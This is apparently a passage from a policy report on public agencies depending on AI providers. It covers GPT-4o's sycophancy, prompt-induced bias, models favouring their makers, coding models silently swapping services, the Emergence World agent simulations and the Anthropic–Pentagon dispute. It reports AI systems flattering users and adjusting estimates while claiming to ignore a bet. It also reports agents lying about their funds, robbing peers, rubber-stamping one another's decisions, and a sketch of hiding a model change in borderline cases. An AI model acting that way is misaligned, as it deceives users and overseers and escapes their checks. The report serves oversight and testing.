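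OpenAI's tests before the launch had missed the problem. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but no test measured flattery, and the company went ahead. It didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be "fairly subtle". According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, all with the same default personality.

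API customers on a date-stamped version of GPT-4o probably kept the old behaviour throughout, since ChatGPT used a custom version. OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch. The case is less reassuring about detection, because OpenAI had full access to the model and strong reasons to get the change right, yet needed several days of live use to see its effects.

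### What a hidden instruction can do to a decision

Neumann and colleagues came close to measuring how far an ordinary-looking prompt can alter a ranking or a refusal, which the Grok incidents don't show. They gave six commercial models from 2024 a description of the person asking, drawn from a set of 50 such as "socialist" or "Christian", and put it either in the system prompt or in that person's own message.

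In the first experiment, each model wrote 200 words about each of the 50 groups for a reader from each group, and a separate program scored how negative the text was. For every group described, the researchers subtracted the lowest score across readers from the highest, then averaged these ranges. A range of zero would mean all readers got equally negative texts. The average range was larger with the system prompt in five of the six models, by up to 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For the sixth, GPT-4o mini, it was smaller by a negligible 0.003.

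In the second experiment, which is closer to public administration, the models ranked four cases by priority in each of 40 invented scenarios, covering areas such as social services, disaster response and health care. The identity of the person asking was irrelevant to the cases, but in five of the six models, describing that person in the system prompt moved the rankings further from the baseline than giving the same description in the user's message. In one organ-transplant scenario, Gemini 1.5 Pro swapped the second and third patients depending on whether the system prompt or the user's message described the user as Black.

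The comparison doesn't show that position alone matters, because the two versions were worded differently. The one in the system prompt also instructed the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity", while the one in the user's message just said "I am" followed by the description. That extra instruction may explain much of the difference. The result is still a concern for public bodies, since one vague sentence that the applicant can't see was enough to reorder patients.

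A prompt can also reduce a bias that is already in the weights. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models for estimates that nobody can easily check, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt mentioned a bet: an estimate on one side of a threshold would send money to a good cause, and an estimate on the other side would send it to a bad one. The threshold was the model's own median answer without the bet, so an unaffected model would land on the good side half the time. If p is the share of answers that did so, the measure is

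bias = 2(p − 0.5)

Across nine questions, each model gave 900 answers where an estimate above the threshold favoured the good cause and 900 where an estimate below it did. GPT-5.6 had a bias of 0.16, meaning that 58 per cent of its answers favoured the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a bias of about 0.8, meaning that about 90 per cent did. The Claude models often wrote in their reasoning that they were ignoring the bet while they adjusted the estimate until it crossed the threshold.

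The researchers ran these tests through the API without a system prompt. When they added the prompt that Anthropic publishes for its chat app, the bias fell by more than half in Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Simply asking Opus 4.7 not to give a biased answer did little. None of the prompts consistently made the models more open about their remaining bias. An agency that chooses the API to avoid the provider's prompt also loses any benefit of that prompt, although it can copy a published one and test it.

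### Preferences that nobody ordered

Betley and colleagues also found models favouring the company that made them. Claude models gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would burst when the user was considering investing in Anthropic than when the user named another company. In another test, the user was choosing between two jobs, one of them dull, and asked only for relevant research. Claude Fable 5 cited a paper on making dull work more interesting in 50 per cent of answers when the dull job was at Anthropic, and in 15 per cent when taking it meant leaving Anthropic.

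The company preferences were mostly small. GPT models showed none in these tests, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google. The researchers developed most of the tests on Claude models, which may make those models look worse than the others. They think the preference for Anthropic is probably an accident of training, since Anthropic instructs Claude in its guidelines not to favour the company when helping users. So a model can favour its provider without anyone at the company having decided that it should, and a public body that finds such a preference can't assume it was deliberate.

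Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, tested whether AI models favour particular companies' services when they write code. They gave 17,014 programming requests to seven models, most of them from 2024, and obtained 591,083 usable answers. The requests covered 30 areas where a program needs an outside service, such as speech recognition. When the models were free to choose, they strongly favoured a few companies. The median Gini index was 0.80, on a scale where 0 means a model uses all providers equally and a value near 1 means it nearly always uses the same one. DeepSeek-V2.5 used Google in 98.6 per cent of its speech-recognition programs.

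When a request included existing code, the models sometimes replaced the service it used with another company's without being asked. This happened in 11,582 answers, 2.0 per cent on average and 3.9 per cent in the worst model. The models switched most often to Google's services and replaced Microsoft's most often. In a separate test with people, 87 per cent didn't notice the replacement.

Self-interest explains only part of this. Gemini chose Google in 8 of the 15 areas where Amazon, Google and Microsoft all compete, but Chinese models favoured the same American companies, though their makers had no obvious reason to promote them. The models in the study are old, so the 2 per cent figure may be out of date, but the results on remedies are still useful. The researchers tested these on a smaller set of requests, chosen partly because they triggered replacements. Asking for a fair and objective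 answer increased replacements in all seven models, while naming the service to keep reduced them in all seven, in GPT-4o from 26.9 to 7.5 per cent. An agency that lets a model write or repair its software should name the services it wants to keep, or it may acquire a new dependence that isn't recorded in any contract.

### A small shift across 800,000 claims

Provider A's models handle about 91 of the ministry's claims an hour, counting nights and weekends. If a new filter makes them wrongly refuse two more claims in every hundred, the harm depends on how long it takes someone to notice.

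| Time until someone stops it | Claims decided | Additional wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, as with Grok in July 2025 | about 1,460 | 29 |
| 5 days, as with GPT-4o | about 11,000 | about 220 |
| 90 days, if the ministry checks its figures every quarter | about 197,000 | about 3,900 |

Mistakes partly cancel out in an office of human caseworkers, and how much they do so depends on how far the caseworkers' errors move together. Let σ be the standard deviation of each decision-maker's error, which is a measure of its typical size, and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two of them. ρ is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. The average of n decision-makers then has the variance

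σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

The variance of a sum contains n terms of size σ², one for each decision-maker, and n(n − 1) terms of size ρσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average, which is the expression above. As the number of decision-makers grows, the term (1 − ρ)/n shrinks but ρ stays the same.

With n = 1,000 and ρ = 0, the variance is σ²/1,000. With ρ = 0.6 it is about 0.6σ², which is 600 times as large, so a thousand agents with that correlation protect against error no better than one or two independent ones would. If each decision-maker's typical error is two percentage points, the average for the whole office is typically off by about 0.06 points when ρ = 0 and about 1.55 points when ρ = 0.6. Across 800,000 claims, that amounts to roughly 500 decisions and 12,400 decisions respectively.

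The value 0.6 is an illustration. Copies of one model with the same instructions could come close to 1, while agents with different instructions and tools might be well below it. Buying from several providers doesn't guarantee a value near 0, because models from different companies share some errors. The formula also assumes that errors vary around zero. If a provider deliberately makes its model stricter, it shifts the average error, and adding agents doesn't reduce that shift.

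### What a quiet change would look like

People caught the Grok changes of May and July within hours because the answers were public and absurd. Some answers about baseball, for example, brought up South African farms. A change that affected refusal letters would be harder to notice, because the letters are private and each claimant normally sees only one.

A competent manipulator would change decisions only in borderline cases, where an official might have decided either way. The decision letter would cite a real rule and a real gap in the evidence. The manipulator could release the change alongside a real improvement, so that overall accuracy rose while one group of claimants did worse. A filter or routing rule could also limit the change to a single kind of case.

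Grok may already be a mild example. The Decoder reports that after xAI reversed the February edit, Grok's answers about Musk, Trump and misinformation remained softer than before. In tests in April, it no longer repeated its earlier criticism. xAI said that the prompt hadn't changed. The Decoder suspects retraining or some other control on the company's servers, but an unrelated update could have had the same effect, and nobody outside xAI could tell which it was. An xAI engineer replied "Good point" when somebody asked for openness about these other controls.

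A single answer wouldn't settle such a case. Betley and colleagues found their biases only by asking the same question hundreds of times with one detail changed, and even then they couldn't tell which individual answers the bias had affected. A ministry doesn't receive claims in pairs that differ by one detail, so its staff would have to look for a change in the total number of errors. Suppose they recheck 100 of provider A's decisions each week and normally find five errors. Two additional wrong refusals in each week's sample would raise the count to seven, but the count typically varies by about two by chance, so no single week would look suspicious. Over thirteen weeks, they would find about 91 errors instead of the expected 65, and chance would typically account for only about eight of the difference. Staff could detect the shift by then if someone had recorded the weekly counts and added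 them up.

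## Testing what a shared model does to a whole population of agents

When a thousand agents decide claims in the same office, they affect one another. They read notes that other agents left in the file, review one another's drafts, and book appointments with the same few medical assessors. The group's behavior therefore depends partly on how each agent reacts to the others, which a test of one agent on its own leaves out. A ministry could test one agent thoroughly and multiply the result if the agents each decided separate claims and never saw one another's work.

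A small change in each agent can have a large effect on the group. Suppose an agent wrongly notes that a certain clinic issues unreliable certificates, and that each such note leads other agents to write g more like it, on average. The first note leads to g copies, these lead to g² more, and the total is

1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g)

as long as g is below 1. If g is 0.90, one false note ends up in ten files. If an update raises g to 0.95, it ends up in twenty. At 1 or above, the note can keep spreading until it runs out of files. Someone testing a single agent would see only that it copies notes slightly more often than before.

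A population test runs the whole group of agents in a closed copy of their surroundings. The testers keep the agents' roles, rules and starting state the same and change only the model. If outcomes differ more between models than between repeated runs of the same model, the model is the likely cause.

### Emergence World: five towns that differ only in the model

Emergence AI, a startup that helps small businesses build AI applications, ran a test of this kind in spring 2026. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated town with more than 40 places, including a library, a police station and a town hall. Ten agents lived in each copy of the town for 15 days. Each agent had a lasting memory, a role such as risk researcher or conflict mediator, and more than 120 tools for moving, talking, writing, trading and voting.

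Agents steadily lost energy and died if it ran out. They needed credits to recharge, and each started with three. They could earn more by presenting their achievements to the other agents, who voted on which of them deserved a grant. Any agent could propose a law, which passed if 70 per cent of the agents voted for it. Passed proposals had real effects in the town and could even delete an agent. The instructions described violence, theft and arson as crimes, but the agents had tools for all three.

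In each of four towns, a single model ran all ten agents. In the fifth, Claude and GPT-5-mini ran two agents each, while Gemini and Grok ran three each. The crime totals below come from Emergence AI's web page *Emergence World*, and the proposal counts for Gemini and GPT-5-mini come from Gizmodo.

| Model | Survivors out of 10 | Crimes | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98 per cent in favour |
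| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 26 proposals, of which 27 per cent failed |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, after about 4 days | 183 | A few proposals, with high approval |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within 7 days | 2 | 2 proposals, no votes |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 (237 in the paper) | Many votes, much disagreement |

Agents given the same roles and rules developed different kinds of societies depending on which model they ran on. The Claude agents added 32 articles to the town's constitution, and their first laws included a tax on inactivity. The Grok agents began punching and robbing one another on the first day and kept retaliating until all of them were dead. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes, but they also failed to do what they needed to do to survive.

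In the Claude town, which looks like the success, 98 per cent of votes were in favour, and that should concern anyone who plans to have agents check other agents. Akkil and colleagues treat 55 to 85 per cent as healthy and anything higher as rubber-stamping. The agents' instructions had explicitly told them not to vote for everything. The figure may somewhat overstate their agreement, because a proposal passed automatically once six agents had joined its proposer, and some of the other three may never have voted. Even so, only about seven of the 332 votes were not in favour. If copies of one model review one another's benefit decisions, their approval may be weak evidence that the decisions are right.

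The Claude town had no recorded crimes but the most proven lies, which a tester who counted only crimes would have missed. In 18 messages, agents asked for help and claimed to have no credits when the town's ledger showed that they had some. The other towns had between zero and seven such messages. The difference is smaller than it looks, because a plea sent to five agents counts as five messages, and the Grok town lasted only a few days.

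### Mixing models did not make the town safe

Three agents survived in the mixed town, more than in the all-Grok or all-GPT-5-mini towns. But if every agent had fared as its model did in its own town, five would have survived, the two Claude agents and the three Gemini agents.

Mixing models in one town restrained some agents and provoked others. Crimes fell from 4.6 to 0.4 per cent of the Grok agents' actions. One Claude agent, which had committed no crimes in the Claude town, threatened and twice robbed a Gemini agent that had burned down its home. That Gemini agent and another Gemini agent committed 216 of the 237 crimes in the paper's count. The third committed only three, so the model alone doesn't explain the agents' behaviour. Crime levelled off in the second week, and Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have developed some restraint. A simpler explanation is that seven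 of the ten agents had died, as Emergence AI's page reports.

A public body may still have good reasons to use several providers, but it can't assume that agents that behave well separately will behave well together.

### How much weight the experiment can bear

Emergence AI, which ran the study, builds agent software and may gain from showing that agents need new safeguards. It ran each set-up several times and reports that the repeats were similar in character, but it gives figures for only one representative run per town. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the difference between, say, 352 and 683 crimes is due to chance. The company's web page puts voting in the mixed town in the healthy range, while its paper puts it near gridlock. The paper also gives two different figures, 28 and 56, for the number of fires the worst arsonist set.

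Ten agents make a very small society, and the models were cheap versions, with Grok's reasoning mode switched off. The deaths in the GPT-5-mini town may have happened because the model struggled with the game's controls. If so, they are weak evidence of how it behaves in groups.

The game also encouraged conflict. The conflict mediator's instructions were to "manufacture productive conflict", and the intelligence specialist's included "Take what you can". Agents could raise their "influence" by punching someone. Agents working in a benefits office wouldn't have a tool for arson, so we can learn almost nothing about public administration from the crime rates. The more general result, that the same set-up can produce very different outcomes with different models, doesn't depend on these details.

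The company released a second round in September. Barkley (2026) reports in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* that the company ran seven towns for 16 days and added shocks such as phishing and misinformation campaigns. In one scenario, agents accepted false information from other agents without checking it and voted to "kill" a fellow agent. This too is the company's own account, but agents accepting information unchecked is a more realistic danger for a ministry than arson.

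### Larger groups and different mixtures

Independent researchers have also found that the choice of model changes the outcome for the group. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) had nine open-weight models play a game that people had played in an earlier experiment. Each of the 625 players had four neighbours, and in every round a player either cooperated with all its neighbours or exploited them. Cooperation differed markedly between models. It also differed between some models and modified versions of them, and these modifications are similar to a provider's updates.

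The agents behaved more alike than people did. The share of rounds in which a player cooperated had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points among people and 7 among agents running the model that best matched the human average. On a second network, where some players had far more neighbours than others, the gap nearly disappeared (16 points against 15), so the lack of variety depends partly on the network's structure.

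Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied what happens as groups grow. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write 9,216 strategies for three games, half with instructions to serve the group and half with instructions to be selfish. In one game, each of n players keeps one unit or puts it into a pot, which is doubled and shared equally among all the players. Everyone gets two units if all contribute and one if nobody does. But a player's own contribution returns only 2/n to that player, which is half a unit in a group of four and about 0.03 in a group of 64.

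The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever model and attitude earned more. On a scale where 0 is the worst possible total for the group and 100 is the best, groups of four ended at 65 in the pot game, while groups of 64 ended at 4. In the other two games, the score fell from 57 to 23 and from 91 to 15 between the same group sizes. Large groups also did poorly for reasons other than imitation. In a game about a shared resource such as a forest, Gemini's strategies did well in every group of four, but in groups of 64 they reached only about 50 even when all of them had instructions to serve the group, a problem that a pilot with four agents would have missed.

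In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) show that replacing one member of a cooperating group with a different model can make the group fail. They ran 3,950 games with five models. In each game, six players start with 40 units each and have ten rounds to collect 120 units together, with each player paying 0, 2 or 4 per round. If they fall short, they may lose everything they have left. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached the target every time, nearly always by paying exactly 2 each per round. When one copy of Qwen3-235B replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen usually paid its share for nine rounds and nothing in the last, which left the total at 118.

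Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 or Grok 4.20 coped with the same partner because they tended to pay more than they needed to. Playing among themselves, both Gemini and Grok reached the target in every game, but overpaying lost Grok 80 per cent of the payoff it could have earned, while Gemini lost 21 per cent. Interviewing the agents would also have revealed little about how they would play. Several models mostly answered correctly when asked which choice had the higher payoff at a given level of risk, but then played much the same way at every level.

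Huynh and colleagues also simulated agents copying whichever model earned more. When all the agents were in one group of six, the model that contributed least did best. When the researchers drew groups of six at random from 30 agents, Gemini did best at moderate and high risk. This need not conflict with the finding of Willis and colleagues that larger groups do worse, because the two studies enlarged different things. Willis and colleagues increased the number of agents sharing one pot, which makes each contribution matter less to the agent making it. Huynh and colleagues kept six agents to a pot and enlarged the population they were drawn from. A ministry should therefore watch in particular how many agents draw on the same queue, budget or file.

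### When a test of one agent is enough

The main objection to population tests is that questioning agents individually can work and costs less. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) built networks of 1,000 agents that decided whether to share a political post after learning how many of their contacts had shared it. The researchers also questioned single agents, 200 times for each combination of post, number of contacts and number of sharers. From these answers alone, they could predict fairly accurately how far a post would spread in the full network, including the point at which it would suddenly reach most agents.

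The prediction worked only if it used measurements of how an agent reacts in its actual position in the network. An agent shared a post at most 1 per cent of the time when 2 of its 10 contacts had shared it, but 20 to 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post, when the same proportion, 20 of 100, had. In networks with a few very well-connected agents, predictions that averaged over these differences had a mean error of 17 to 38 percentage points.

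Repeated exposure also matters. If f(i) is the chance that an agent shares a post when it has just seen the i-th contact do so, then the chance that it has shared by the m-th is

F(m) = 1 − (1 − f(1))(1 − f(2)) … (1 − f(m))

An agent with a 10 per cent chance of sharing each time it is asked has a 41 per cent chance of sharing at least once if it is asked five times. Someone who asked it only once would expect a 10 per cent chance.

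These agents had no memory and saw only the post and two numbers, so the method's success isn't surprising. The agents in Emergence World remembered old injuries and acted on them days later, and nobody has shown that single-agent tests can predict such behavior. A ministry can use the cheaper single-agent tests for simple steps, such as how an agent treats a certificate when the file contains zero, one or five warnings about the clinic. It still needs a population test for agents that keep memories or share resources.

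### A test to run before accepting an update

Suppose provider A offers the invented ministry a new version of its model. Two of provider A's three vendors, with 70 per cent of claims, would get the new weights at once. The other has pinned the old version and handles 10 per cent, and provider B's model decides the remaining 20 per cent. The ministry should therefore test three populations:

- before the update: 80 per cent old model, 20 per cent provider B;
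- during the transition: 70 per cent new, 10 per cent old, 20 per cent provider B;
- after it: 80 per cent new, 20 per cent provider B.

The ministry keeps everything else fixed: the agents' instructions and tools, the order of the cases, the number of assessors' appointments, and the shared notes. Emergence World started with empty memories, but a ministry updates a system that is already running, so each run should start from the same copy of the ministry's real notes. In this example, 200 agents work through 2,000 closed claims that officials decided without a model. The ministry runs each population ten times, because agents that influence one another can produce different results each time. It also repeats the test with 20 agents and a tenth of the claims and appointments. If the larger group does clearly worse, the ministry should test an even larger one before trusting the result.

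The ministry has to write down its limits before it sees any results. The limits below are examples.

| What to measure | How | What stops the update |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | Compare with the officials' decisions, for everyone and for each large group of claimants | A rise of more than 0.5 percentage points |
| Quality of review | Give the reviewing agents 100 drafts with known errors | They catch fewer than in any run before the update |
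| Spread of mistakes | Put one false note in a file and count the files that repeat it | More files than in any run before the update |
| Honesty and permissions | Compare agents' messages and actions with the logs | One skipped approval, or clearly more false statements |
| Shared queues | Record the wait for an assessor | A backlog that keeps growing |

If the rate of wrong refusals rose by 0.5 percentage points, there would be 3,500 more of them a year among the 700,000 claims that the new weights reach. If the old population wrongly refuses 3.0 per cent of claims on average, and its runs range from 2.7 to 3.3 per cent, an average of 3.6 per cent in the new population should stop the update. A rise to 3.1 per cent could easily be chance, and statistical tests can help to judge whether it is. Testers should use the logs to determine whether a statement was false, because a model used as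 a judge makes many mistakes. In the mixed town, a classifier flagged 28 statements as deceptive, but Akkil and colleagues could confirm only 12.

If only the transitional population fails, the ministry can accept the update provided all three vendors switch on the same day. If the final population fails, the vendors should stay on the old version while the provider looks for the cause, so the old version must remain available.

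The main test uses 60,000 decisions, about as many as the ministry makes in three weeks, so it would be too large to run for every minor update. For those, the ministry could run only the drafts with known errors and the false note, and save the full test for new weights and changes to how agents work together.

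## When a provider withdraws access or changes its terms

Testing an update protects a ministry only while the provider keeps supplying the model on terms the ministry can accept. A provider can also influence public decisions without changing the model, by threatening to stop the service, raise its price or forbid certain uses. A public body can easily detect this pressure if the provider states its demand openly, but it may still have to give way if it can't leave the provider in time.

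### What makes a threat credible

Suppose provider A tells the invented ministry that it will cut off all three of its vendors unless the government drops a planned law on AI companies. Let v be the number of claims that provider A's models decide each month, f the number that staff could decide without them, T the switching time and n the notice period, both in months. If T is longer than n, the backlog by the time a replacement works is

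(v − f)(T − n)

Provider A's models decide about 66,700 claims a month, and the ministry's 60 caseworkers could decide about 8,300. If switching providers took nine months and the ministry got no notice, 525,000 claims would pile up. Three months' notice would reduce that backlog to 350,000. If switching took only one month, the backlog would be about 58,000, even without notice.

The backlog also roughly indicates how far the provider could raise its price. At an hour per claim and $50 an hour, deciding 525,000 claims by hand would cost about $26 million. The provider could add almost that much to its charges over the nine months and still be cheaper.

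People without income may lose their homes if their benefit claims wait nine months, so a minister would probably give in long before the backlog peaked.

A provider that cuts off a ministry loses revenue and alarms its other customers. A threat to do so is therefore more believable from a company that earns 1 per cent of its revenue from the ministry than from one that earns half. But officials who know they can't manage without the provider may drop a law it opposes without being threatened, and no test of the model would reveal why.

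### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The best-documented conflict over a provider's terms began in autumn 2025 between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms for it permitted uses such as offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

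When Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI makes surveillance possible on a scale that existing law doesn't address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

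On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products might compromise government systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February.

The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence. Both men expected Anthropic to keep supplying the Pentagon during the transition, and Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences if it didn't help. Hegseth signed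 the formal designation on 3 March. A day later his negotiator, Emil Michael, was still exchanging contract language with Amodei and wrote that they were "very close".

### How long it took to replace Claude

Many civilian agencies stopped using Claude within days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it on 27 February, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. On 2 March, the Department of Health and Human Services told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". This work is much easier to do before an order to stop using a model. Government lawyers later described the agencies as choosing among "optional" models. The agencies probably moved quickly because an office can drop an optional assistant overnight if no decision depends on it.

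The Pentagon gave itself more time. On 5 March its chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, which would have been by 1 September. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* gives 30 September, almost seven months after the order, as the deadline for ending all activities involving Anthropic. These are deadlines rather than measured switching times, and the litigation may have affected the pace. Still, the Pentagon planned for at least six months even though Gemini had been available on GenAI.mil since December. Trade associations told the court that contractors had to re-engineer products they had built with Claude.

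### Whether Anthropic could have switched Claude off

Michael warned in his memorandum justifying the designation that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. The evidence in the California case contradicted this. Anthropic hands over a fixed copy of the model and can't see the Pentagon's prompts, change the copy or shut it down. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new version before anyone may use it. The government stopped defending the claim in court and argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a sabotaged new version.

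So Anthropic could not control the copy already in use, but it could decide what to supply next and on what terms. Its ban on surveillance was a contractual promise that it had no technical means of enforcing. A public body that reaches a model over the internet is more exposed to the provider's decisions. In 2025, for example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests until Anthropic and its partners arranged a version suited to the work.

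### What the courts decided

The government had excluded Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

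In the second case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused on 8 April to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with military purchasing during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

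On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The law in this case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic does this by training Claude to refuse certain tasks (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). He saw no reason to doubt that the company had "noble intentions" (RedState, *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic*, 2026), but the majority held that motive was irrelevant.

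| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does it require bad intent? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation and wider bans unlawful | Pentagon may exclude Claude from its contracts |

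The majority thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency, and on a claim that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms. About what appears to be the same incident, Lin had found only that an unnamed Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in an operation, and that Amodei later told the Pentagon the company had no objection. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought that this law also required malicious intent.

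The government no longer claimed that Anthropic could manipulate a deployed copy. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply altered updates. That is a sensible concern for a buyer, but it applies to every provider. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing. In California the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other such models.

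On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse (2026) expected the court to grant it because the full court had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The California injunction still blocks the wider measures.

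### A private veto or a refusal to sell

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Voters can remove the politicians who direct the armed forces, but not Amodei. Michael also said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for permission to exceed one of its limits. A public body that has to phone its supplier before an urgent decision has given up some control over that decision. Refusals trained into a model are harder to deal with, because neither side can waive them during a call.

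Anthropic's defenders can answer that it only declined to sell its product for two purposes. The Pentagon had worked under the same restrictions for two years and had praised the product. Anthropic offered to help it move to another supplier, and Hegseth said he had many other vendors. The restrictions applied only to Claude, so the government could still use another company's model for surveillance or weapons as far as the law allowed.

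Which view is more convincing depends on whether the Pentagon could get what it needed elsewhere in time, and its conduct supports both answers. If the other vendors were good enough, Anthropic's limits were ordinary terms of sale. Yet Hegseth also threatened to compel the company to supply Claude and demanded up to six more months of service, which suggests that some work depended on it. Terms that would only inconvenience a buyer with a tested replacement can constrain an elected government that has none. Having several suppliers would help little if they all imposed the same limits.

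A state can also coerce a provider. Lin found that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, and more than a hundred business customers contacted the company in alarm. Varona (2026) reports in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* that Anthropic now argues the Washington ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The Pentagon asked only for freedom in its own use of Claude. But a government that can force a provider to abandon its limits might also force it to alter a model on which courts, regional governments or foreign ministries rely. Those bodies would then need protection from both the provider and its government.

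### Other ways to lose a service

Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch in June 2026 because of a government order. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June after a US export-control directive required it to cut off foreign nationals. The directive covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreign nationals, so it shut out all customers worldwide, according to Appwrite's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 access suspended*.

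The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). If all the ministry's claims with provider A had depended on such a model, losing it for 19 days would have delayed about 42,000 of them. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so customers who had tested one of them could have switched to it. The register should therefore record which government can order each provider to withdraw access, and whether an older model from the same provider would be an adequate substitute.

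A change in pricing terms can make a system too expensive for a public body to run. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped allowing people to run agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, on its flat-rate subscriptions. Agents can work all night, so a fee that covers a person's use may not cover an agent's. Before building on a flat rate, a public body should calculate what the same work would cost by the token and whether it could afford that.

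A provider can also cut off a vendor whose customers are not involved in any dispute. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it planned to end access to its models for Cursor, a coding tool. If provider A did the same to the ministry's largest vendor, either the vendor would have to switch models or the ministry would have to switch vendors to keep processing 400,000 claims a year. The ministry might have no say in the provider's decision, because its contract is with the vendor.

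A provider may restrict its models for good safety reasons. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a pause in tool use for its most capable models. A pause that covers only the company's internal models doesn't affect customers. If a pause also covered the ministry's agents, they could still draft a ruling from text that staff pasted in, but they couldn't open a case file or send a letter. A routine check that the model responds wouldn't detect the loss of tool use.

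### A day without the provider

A public body can find out how well it would cope with losing a provider by switching that provider off for a working day. It should tell its senior managers and vendors in advance, but not the caseworkers, because people who expect a drill will finish urgent work the day before. The drill should exclude any decision whose delay could endanger someone. Staff can rehearse these decisions, such as child-protection referrals, with closed cases in a copy of the system. The drill also needs a rule for stopping early, such as restoring the service if an urgent payment is about to miss its deadline.

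At nine in the morning, staff block the provider's apps and platform, and each vendor disables its own connection to the provider's models. The vendors have to take part because their servers may call the provider without going through the ministry's network. Staff then compare what fails with what they expected from the register, since any unexpected failure reveals a dependence that nobody had listed.

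| What to record | How | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
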